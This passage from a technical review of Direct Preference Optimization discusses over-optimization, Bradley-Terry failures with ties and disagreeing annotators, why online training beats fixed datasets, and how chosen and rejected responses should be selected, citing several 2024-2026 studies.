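HyPO did better than DPO while staying closer to the reference model. A larger β would also have kept DPO closer, so these figures don't show how the methods compare at equal KL divergence. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered its MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while training it with HyPO left the score almost unchanged at 8.09. HyPO also had a higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, 30.7% to DPO's 28.4%. HyPO's summaries still had lower win rates than PPO's, so Song and colleagues suspect that coverage doesn't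 fully explain the advantage of reinforcement learning.

### Over-optimization

The DPO loss permits the gibberish policy, but a real training run may never reach it. Measurements of quality during training show how soon DPO models start to get worse.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO, IPO and SLiC, another loss that needs no separate reward model, at seven values of β. The experiments used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained on about 92,000 TL;DR pairs. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries of 256 posts with the summaries in the dataset.

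As KL divergence from the reference model grew, the win rate rose and then fell. In 6.9-billion-parameter runs with a weak KL constraint, the win rate usually peaked within the first 25% of a single pass through the data, then declined as KL divergence kept growing. No pair had appeared twice by then, so repeated training on the same pairs can't explain the early peak. With batches of 128, a quarter of a pass is about 180 updates, and the first 150 used a reduced learning rate as a warm-up. The researchers tested only a few checkpoints per run, so the exact peak is uncertain.

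The smallest model moved farthest from the reference and started to decline almost immediately. The largest was more robust, and with IPO it showed little or no over-optimization. For all three losses, the win rate roughly followed a formula first used for explicit reward models:

$$d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the data support a hump but not this particular formula.

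Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward tracked the win rate, so they were of almost no use for predicting the decline. A length penalty didn't prevent it. Rafailov and colleagues found the same hump when they plotted the win rate against the drop in the log-probability of held-out chosen responses, with the win rate improving at moderate drops and declining at large ones.

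They attribute over-optimization to the many policies that minimize the loss. They trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences, with β set to 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. All three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, though repeated DPO runs gave noisy results. This supports their explanation but doesn't show that unseen responses caused the decline in the summarization models.

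*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports that offline DPO with a low β made a model less reliable at producing a required output format on unfamiliar prompts. Setting β too high also made it harder for the model to follow the format. An online reinforcement-learning method kept a 100% success rate even without a KL penalty.

RLHF can also suffer from over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied this by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people to label data for a second reward model. Optimizing the second model's score too far can lower true quality, because that model is an imperfect proxy. RLHF scores the policy's own responses during training, but the reward model may score them inaccurately.

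### Preferences that break the Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model assigns no probability to ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, added pairs of nearly equal quality to DPO's training data for translation and summarization. Quality fell at almost every KL divergence, and the policy stayed closer to the reference model. They then tried two losses that do assign ties a probability. In one, a response whose reward is higher by $D$ wins with probability $\sigma(D - \log 3)$, so two equally good responses tie half the time. Training on a tie moves the reward difference toward zero. With these losses, adding ties didn't lower quality. An explicit reward model could use the same formulas, so ties don't give either method an advantage.

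Disagreement between groups of people is harder to fix. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, assume that each type of annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model with its own rewards. They aim for the policy that maximizes the average reward across types. In one of their examples, two types are equally common:

| Response | Type 1 reward | Type 2 reward | Average |
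|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

The second response has the highest average, but it beats the first in only 50.2% of comparisons. The first beats the third 57.5% of the time, while the second beats it only 52.0% of the time, so the first looks better when the third appears more often in the data. DPO ranks the second response highest when the third makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but ranks the first highest when the third makes up 4%.

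Shirali and colleagues prove that, with enough data, DPO's implicit reward ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the chance of beating a random response from the dataset. The ranking therefore depends on how developers sampled the responses, even if the data cover every response and the policy can represent any distribution over them. No single Bradley–Terry reward fits all three percentages, so DPO again produces a compromise weighted by the number of comparisons. Training an explicit reward model on the same labels produces the same compromise, and they say that similar conclusions apply to RLHF.

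The Borda count can also favor answers that nobody likes very much. Suppose one group strongly prefers long summaries, an equally large group strongly prefers short ones, and a third group slightly prefers medium ones. With the rewards that Shirali and colleagues chose, long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, and medium ones have an average of 1. But medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative, so DPO ranks them first. This preference is so small that, with β = 1 and a uniform reference, DPO would give each length a probability of about one third.

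They found a similar pattern in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. After they estimated rewards for three political groups, the answer with the highest Borda count was only the second or third choice of each group. A moderate change in how often each answer appeared as an alternative changed which answer ranked first.

Whether average reward is the right goal is partly a value judgment, because averaging lets strong preferences outweigh weak ones. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the average from anonymous comparisons. If each comparison comes with a second one from the same annotator, a modified DPO loss can partly correct for disagreement. With labels from every type of annotator on every pair, another loss finds the right policy given enough data, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree.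 Shirali and colleagues also prove that no direct loss of this kind can use the other pairs and still guarantee finding the right policy. Using all the data would require separate reward models for different annotators, which brings back the extra training and storage that DPO was meant to avoid.

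## Do fresh responses teach more than a fixed dataset?

In most controlled comparisons, DPO produces better answers when the current model writes the responses, even if the labels come from a reward model trained on the same human judgments as the fixed dataset. Researchers disagree about the reason. Fixed pairs require far fewer resources, though, and some ways of choosing them work far better than others.

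### Three training loops

Offline DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so most of the cost comes before training. For Tülu 3, strong models (some with about 70 billion parameters) answered 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scored the answers. The scoring alone cost about $10,000, according to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025).

Iterative DPO needs new pairs for every round. In the standard form, described in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, the current policy also becomes the reference model for the next round. People can label the new responses, but a reward model is cheaper. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025), the policy generated 25 responses to each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became the pair. With 100,000 prompts, that means generating and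 scoring 2.5 million responses per round.

Online DPO generates and labels new responses for every batch, so the labeler has to run alongside training. Guo and colleagues proposed this version in 2024, using another language model as the labeler.

Replacing the reference model in each round also weakens the KL penalty. If every round reaches its optimum for the same reward, two rounds multiply the original probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ twice, which is the same as one round with half the β. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the probability of C, the best answer, rises from 0.200 to 0.529 after one round and to 0.801 after two. An iterative run may therefore beat an offline run just because it moves farther from the original model, so a fair comparison needs to account for KL divergence.

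### DPO against PPO

The original DPO experiments favored DPO over PPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. People comparing the two methods' summaries directly chose DPO's 58% of the time. DPO also did better on news articles, which neither method had trained on, beating the reference summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO. The dialogue test had no comparable PPO model. The researchers tried a public one, but it did no better than its base model.

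Xu and colleagues' 2024 comparison found the reverse after tuning PPO. The most important changes were normalizing the estimates of how much better than expected each response was, using large batches, and slowly updating the reference model toward the policy. PPO then beat DPO in every test, from dialogue to programming. Their 34-billion-parameter PPO model solved 22.4% of problems on a competitive programming benchmark, but they compare this with 16.4% for AlphaCode, an earlier system, rather than with a DPO result.

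Updating the reference model during training, as iterative DPO does, loosens the KL penalty, so some of PPO's gain may come from being able to move farther from the original model. Lambert reads the published comparisons as showing that DPO is only slightly behind PPO.

PPO and offline DPO differ in both their loss and their data, so these results can't show which one matters. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates the two better by comparing offline DPO, online DPO, a "semi-online" version that falls between them, and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that needs no critic. On both math and instruction following, the other three methods performed about equally well and far better than offline DPO.

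This suggests that the source of the responses matters more than the choice between DPO and reinforcement learning. The math result may not generalize, however, because software can check math answers, so each fresh response gets a new, reliable label. A reward model trained on the original preference pairs can't add information in this way.

### The same loss with fixed or fresh responses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) removed that advantage in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used IPO, the relative of DPO with a finite target margin, and changed only where the responses came from.

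The experiments used a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters in place of human annotators. It relabeled the response pairs in four public datasets, covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chatbot Arena. Offline IPO trained a 770-million-parameter policy on these pairs. Online IPO used the same pairs to train a proxy preference model of the same size, which then labeled the responses that the policy wrote during training. The golden model judged the results on 2,048 prompts.

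With both online and offline training, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence from the SFT model grew. At the same KL divergence, online training generally did better, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The lead was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for the other two. Tuning can't explain the lead, because Tang and colleagues tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training. However, the online runs needed more computation, which KL divergence doesn't measure.

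They then tested five possible explanations.

Online training's advantage seems to depend more on when the model sees each response than on how varied the responses are. Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and used the pairs as a fixed dataset. Training on them in the original order reproduces the online run, apart from small numerical differences. When they shuffled the pairs, most of the advantage disappeared, although the responses and labels were the same. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where results stayed close to those of online training. A little shuffling did no harm, which fits the success of semi-online DPO. Responses apparently need to be recent, but they don't have to come from the latest version of the model.

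The quality of the fixed responses might be too low. To test this, the researchers generated both responses in every pair with the final online policy, which had a very high win rate. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the SFT model.

Tang and colleagues say that this contradicts the theory of IPO, which they take to predict a policy better than the source of the data, but that prediction leaves out the KL penalty. With β = 0.1, the objective is the win rate against the data source minus 0.1 times the KL divergence from the SFT model. If the source has a KL divergence of 10, it scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, while the SFT model scores at least 0. The optimal policy can therefore be closer to the SFT model than the source is, and weaker than the source. The theory doesn't predict a large improvement, though it also doesn't explain why the improvement was so small.

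The proxy preference model ordered 70–90% of its training pairs correctly, while offline policies peaked at about 70%, so better labels may help online training. But offline policies that ordered more pairs correctly didn't write noticeably better answers.

Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with SFT on the better response of each pair, so the loss no longer pushed down the probability of the rejected one. Online training still did better on most datasets, but shuffling its data no longer made a difference. Coverage can therefore explain the gap with SFT, while the order of the data matters with IPO.

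Larger policies, with 3 and 11 billion parameters, had higher peak win rates, but the gap between online and offline training closed slowly. Training on shuffled online data caught up with online training faster on two of the three tasks tested.

The models were small by current standards, and the golden model's preferences are probably simpler than people's. Tang and colleagues also tested on training prompts, so their results provide little evidence about new ones. The shuffling experiment is still unusually informative because the two runs share every response and every label.

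### Why offline policies classify better and write worse

On the fixed preference pairs, offline policies reached 60–70% accuracy while online policies stayed below 50%. The online policies nevertheless wrote better answers.

The margin measures relative changes in probability, whereas the quality of a model's answers depends on which responses get most of the probability. Suppose a model gives one bad response 20% of the time and another one time in a million. Halving the probability of either adds log 2 ≈ 0.69 to the margin of its pair, but halving the first changes 10% of the model's answers, while halving the second changes almost none.

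An offline policy can therefore become a good classifier by making unlikely responses even less likely. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the chosen responses in the dataset lost probability under every method, but most under offline training.

Online training has the opposite bias because it compares only responses that the model is currently likely to write. As the model changes, the old dataset's responses become rare, and training does little to make the model rank them correctly. Tang and colleagues add that each improvement also changes the responses in the next batch, so the model never trains on a fixed set.

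Even the online policies ranked pairs of their own answers no better than chance. If preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model, a policy at the theoretical optimum would rank all such pairs correctly, so all the policies were probably far from that optimum.

### What fresh sampling does to the gradient

The equations show a more specific difference. At the start of training, every DPO weight is 0.5. If the current policy wrote both responses independently, the average update points in the direction

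$$2\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[P(y)\,\nabla_\theta \ell_\theta(y)\big]$$

where $P(y)$ is the probability that $y$ beats another response from the same policy. To see why, note that training pushes a response up with probability $P(y)$ and down with probability $1 - P(y)$, for a net push of $2P(y) - 1$. The constant −1 has no effect, because the average of $\nabla_\theta \ell_\theta(y)$ over the policy's own responses is zero. (This follows from the fact that probabilities sum to one.)

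Averaged over the policy's own fresh responses, the DPO update points in the direction that most quickly raises the policy's win rate against a frozen copy of itself. A basic reinforcement-learning algorithm rewarded for winning would follow the same direction, which makes the similar performance of online DPO and GRPO less surprising. When the responses come from another source, the average is weighted by what that source writes, so a mistake that the policy makes often but the source never makes has no direct influence on the update.

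Fixed pairs sampled from the reference model come from the same distribution as the policy's own responses only at the first step, before training changes the policy. Online training restores this match by sampling new pairs from the current policy for every batch. Even then, the weights on the pairs in the DPO gradient move away from 0.5 once the policy differs from the reference model.

### Is judging easier than writing?

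Swamy and colleagues ask why training with a reward model on fresh responses would help more than offline DPO. The reward model learns from the same preferences as offline DPO, and sampling more responses adds no human judgments, so using a reward model can only lose information. They prove that both methods lead to the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards and optimization is perfect.

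They nevertheless found a clear gap between online and offline DPO when they trained Pythia models on TL;DR, with GPT-4o as the judge and the same DPO settings throughout. Their "online DPO" is one round of iterative DPO, since the policy writes all its responses before the round begins. This round did better than offline DPO with the same number of gradient steps. A round that started from the offline DPO model improved it further, without new human labels. The gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points when they reduced the amount of preference data.

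Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a simple rule from limited data, and the second stage then has to search only the policies that are best according to some simple rule, while offline DPO has to search all policies. If they are right, the gap should disappear when judging is as hard as writing, or when there is enough data to determine the policy completely.

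To test the first prediction, they shortened the summaries to two words, which makes writing a summary almost as simple as judging one. Another round of training then improved the offline model's win rate by about one point at most. They also tried rewarding ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary's wording matches a human-written one. A judge has to know the human summary to compute this, and anyone who knows it can copy it. The extra round didn't help in this case either.

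Both results fit the explanation, but each could also have another cause. Two-word responses leave far less room for the policy to drift away from the data. In the ROUGE-L test, a reward model without access to the human summaries may give poor labels, and no method that relies on poor labels would work well.

The shuffling experiment is harder to reconcile with this view. The shuffled dataset contained the same proxy-model judgments as the online run, so any advantage of learning to judge first should have remained. Razin and colleagues' Hamiltonian-cycle experiment also showed that a policy can learn to judge answers without learning to produce them. The difference in difficulty may explain why explicit reward models give better labels, but it doesn't explain why the order of those labels matters.

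### Better coverage, or less harm from the downward push?

The theory in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* offers another explanation, which builds on the result that a response gains probability if it wins more often than the policy implies. In the same simplified setting, the change in probability is also proportional to how often the response appears in the data, so training does little for good responses that are rare. An improving policy generates good responses more often, so fresh sampling strengthens the training signal from them.

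The paper goes further and states that a response missing from the data doesn't change in probability. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) states a similar theorem. Neither claim can be literally true of a softmax. In the earlier example, one training step on a pair that preferred C to A raised B's probability from 0.300 to 0.322, although B wasn't in the pair. In the first paper's own one-pair experiment, a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely.

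More importantly, shuffling mattered for IPO on most datasets, which can't be explained only by which responses appear in the data.

That result fits better with the squeezing effect, which is strongest when training pushes down responses that the model would rarely write. In a shuffled dataset, early steps push down responses from a later policy, and late steps push down responses that the policy has already become unlikely to write. In an online run, the rejected response is always one that the current model might write. If this explanation is right, order should also stop mattering when training doesn't push responses down, as Tang and colleagues found with SFT on the better response.

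The evidence for this is indirect because nobody measured squeezing in these runs, but the explanation accounts for one more of Swamy and colleagues' results. When they built the fixed dataset from the SFT model's own responses, a round of training with fresh samples from that model did about as well as offline DPO, because both datasets were equally close to the starting model. A new round starting from the offline DPO model still helped, as expected, because the old pairs no longer matched that model's responses.

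The explanations can all be partly right. A good reward model labels responses accurately, coverage determines which behavior those labels can affect, and using recent responses limits the side effects of lowering the probability of rejected ones.

### The quality of chosen responses

Many developers can't afford to generate responses throughout training, so the choice of fixed pairs matters to them. Pan and colleagues tested how this choice affects results, using the 8-billion-parameter SFT model from Tülu 3. A reward model sorted five responses to each prompt into tiers from best to worst, and they varied either the chosen or the rejected response while holding the other's tier fixed. The table shows results for UltraFeedback prompts, averaged over three runs. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates are length-controlled.

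| Chosen / rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.7 | 76.8 | 74.3 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 79.3 | 76.5 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 79.5 | 77.0 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 80.4 | 77.4 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | 80.2 | 76.7 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 79.0 | 76.0 |

Improving the chosen responses raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by up to 10.7 points, while changing the rejected responses moved it by less than 3. The effects on math and instruction following were much smaller.

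When the rejected response is always the worst one, a better chosen response also widens the quality gap between the two, so Pan and colleagues ran a second set of experiments to separate these effects. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap similar added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, whereas widening the gap with identical chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4.

They explain this with a formula for the policy that minimizes the DPO loss. If chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, then

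$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When β = 1 and the reference model writes the rejected responses, the policy equals $\pi_w$, the distribution of chosen responses. Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen responses limit how well the policy can perform.

The conclusion doesn't hold at the usual values of β. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the chosen responses have a slightly better mix of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. With β = 1, the policy matches that mix. With β = 0.1, the ratio of chosen to reference probability is raised to the tenth power, and C's probability becomes 0.97. The policy is then much better than the average chosen response, because it exaggerates the difference between the chosen responses and the reference model.

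Training comes close to copying the chosen responses when those responses are fixed and the current policy writes the rejected ones. For small β, the weights stay near 0.5 and the downward push averages out to zero, for the same reason that the constant did above. This leaves SFT on the chosen responses plus a small KL penalty. In Pan and colleagues' tests on UltraFeedback, this form of online DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and plain SFT scored 35.8. Fresh rejected responses alone therefore add little if the chosen ones always come from a fixed source. The advantage of fully online training depends on comparing the policy's own responses with one another.

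### Learning from the difference between two weak models

Geng and colleagues show that DPO can push a model far beyond what the chosen responses contain. In one experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote an average of 5.9 sections with bold headings per answer. SFT on responses with three sections lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three sections to two raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, while training on pairs in which both responses had three sections left the initial average almost unchanged.

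The researchers call this delta learning because the model learns from the difference between the responses. To test it on general ability, they started from the same Tülu 3 SFT model that Pan and colleagues used. A small model wrote every chosen response and an even smaller one from the same family wrote every rejected response, with no judge involved. The table shows averages over 11 benchmarks. The SFT model averaged 57.2.

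| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | – | 63.0 |

The best of these datasets matched the original Tülu 3 pairs, and generating its responses took about 6% as much computation. Assuming that the larger model's response was better also worked about as well as using a judge. GPT-4o rated the larger model's response better in 80.5% of pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave a similar average of 62.9. The recipe also worked with OLMo 2 7B, which averaged 55.0 with it and 54.8 with the developers' own preference data.

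The chosen model, Qwen 2.5 3B, solved 63.1% of problems on the MATH benchmark, twice the SFT model's 31.2%, so some of the improvement may come from its strength in math. The dataset from the 1.5-billion-parameter model produced a gain of 2.1 points. It is a cleaner test of the idea because that model's average was more than 11 points below the SFT model's.

Geng and colleagues also prove that the idea can work for logistic regression, where a single vector defines each classifier. Suppose two teachers have cosine similarities of 0.5 and 0.3 with the ideal vector. The difference between their unit vectors has a dot product of 0.2 with the ideal vector, so moving toward the better teacher and away from the worse one can improve even a student with a similarity of 0.8. The difference also contains the teachers' errors. In high dimensions, these are unlikely to line up with the student's own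 errors, but they build up if training continues too long.

### When good pairs do harm

To see how large the difference should be, the researchers tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average difference in ratings grew to about 0.55, then leveled off. Once the chosen responses came from a model about as strong as the one being trained, raising their quality further also helped little.

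The model got worse when the chosen response came from a 72B model and the rejected one came from a 32B or 14B model. Both responses were usually much better than the SFT model's own, and both became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was suppressing good behavior.

Tang and colleagues saw a similar failure when a strong online policy generated both responses. In both cases, the rejected response was better than what the model would normally write and differed little from the chosen one. Such pairs may look ideal to a developer who selects only for quality.

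### Do the findings about data conflict?

Pan and colleagues say that the quality of the chosen response matters most, and Geng and colleagues say that the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses does. Their findings conflict less than these claims suggest. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, even low-tier chosen responses doubled the AlpacaEval 2 score, so training didn't require excellent examples. Geng and colleagues found that quality matters when the chosen responses are much worse than the model's own.

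The two groups may have measured the same relationship over different ranges of gap size. If all of Pan and colleagues' gaps were already past the point where results level off, widening them would have little effect. Their reward model uses a different scale from GPT-4o's ratings, so the gaps can't be compared directly. The studies also used different sets of benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 accounted for nearly half of the total improvement between Pan and colleagues' low-tier and best chosen responses, but it is only one of the 11 benchmarks in the other study.

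Another of Pan and colleagues' results complicates their claim that rejected responses matter little. They mixed in rejected responses written by the model itself until on-policy data made up 10% of the total. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4, a larger change than they got by varying the quality tier of the rejected responses. With low-quality chosen responses, the same addition raised the score by only 1.9 points. A rejected response's source may therefore matter more than its quality, as long as the chosen response is good.

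Pan and colleagues kept the on-policy share at 10–20% because earlier reports had linked larger shares to unstable training. A large share did cause problems for the larger Apertus 1.5 model, but fully online DPO worked well for Lanchantin and colleagues.

### How open recipes combine these ideas

The open recipes use both contrast and fresh responses. Tülu 3 used strong models and an expensive judge to make good fixed pairs. Some Olmo 3 pairs follow the design of delta learning, with the chosen response from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. The two models differ much more in size than those in delta learning, and the chosen model is stronger. Such pairs need no judge, and developers can reuse them for several models.

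Ministral 3 and Apertus 1.5 instead use fresh responses late in training. The larger Apertus model goes through offline DPO before online training, which makes sense given the evidence. Fixed pairs can introduce behavior that the model rarely produces on its own and that would be hard to teach from its own samples. Online training can then correct the mistakes that appear in the model's own responses.
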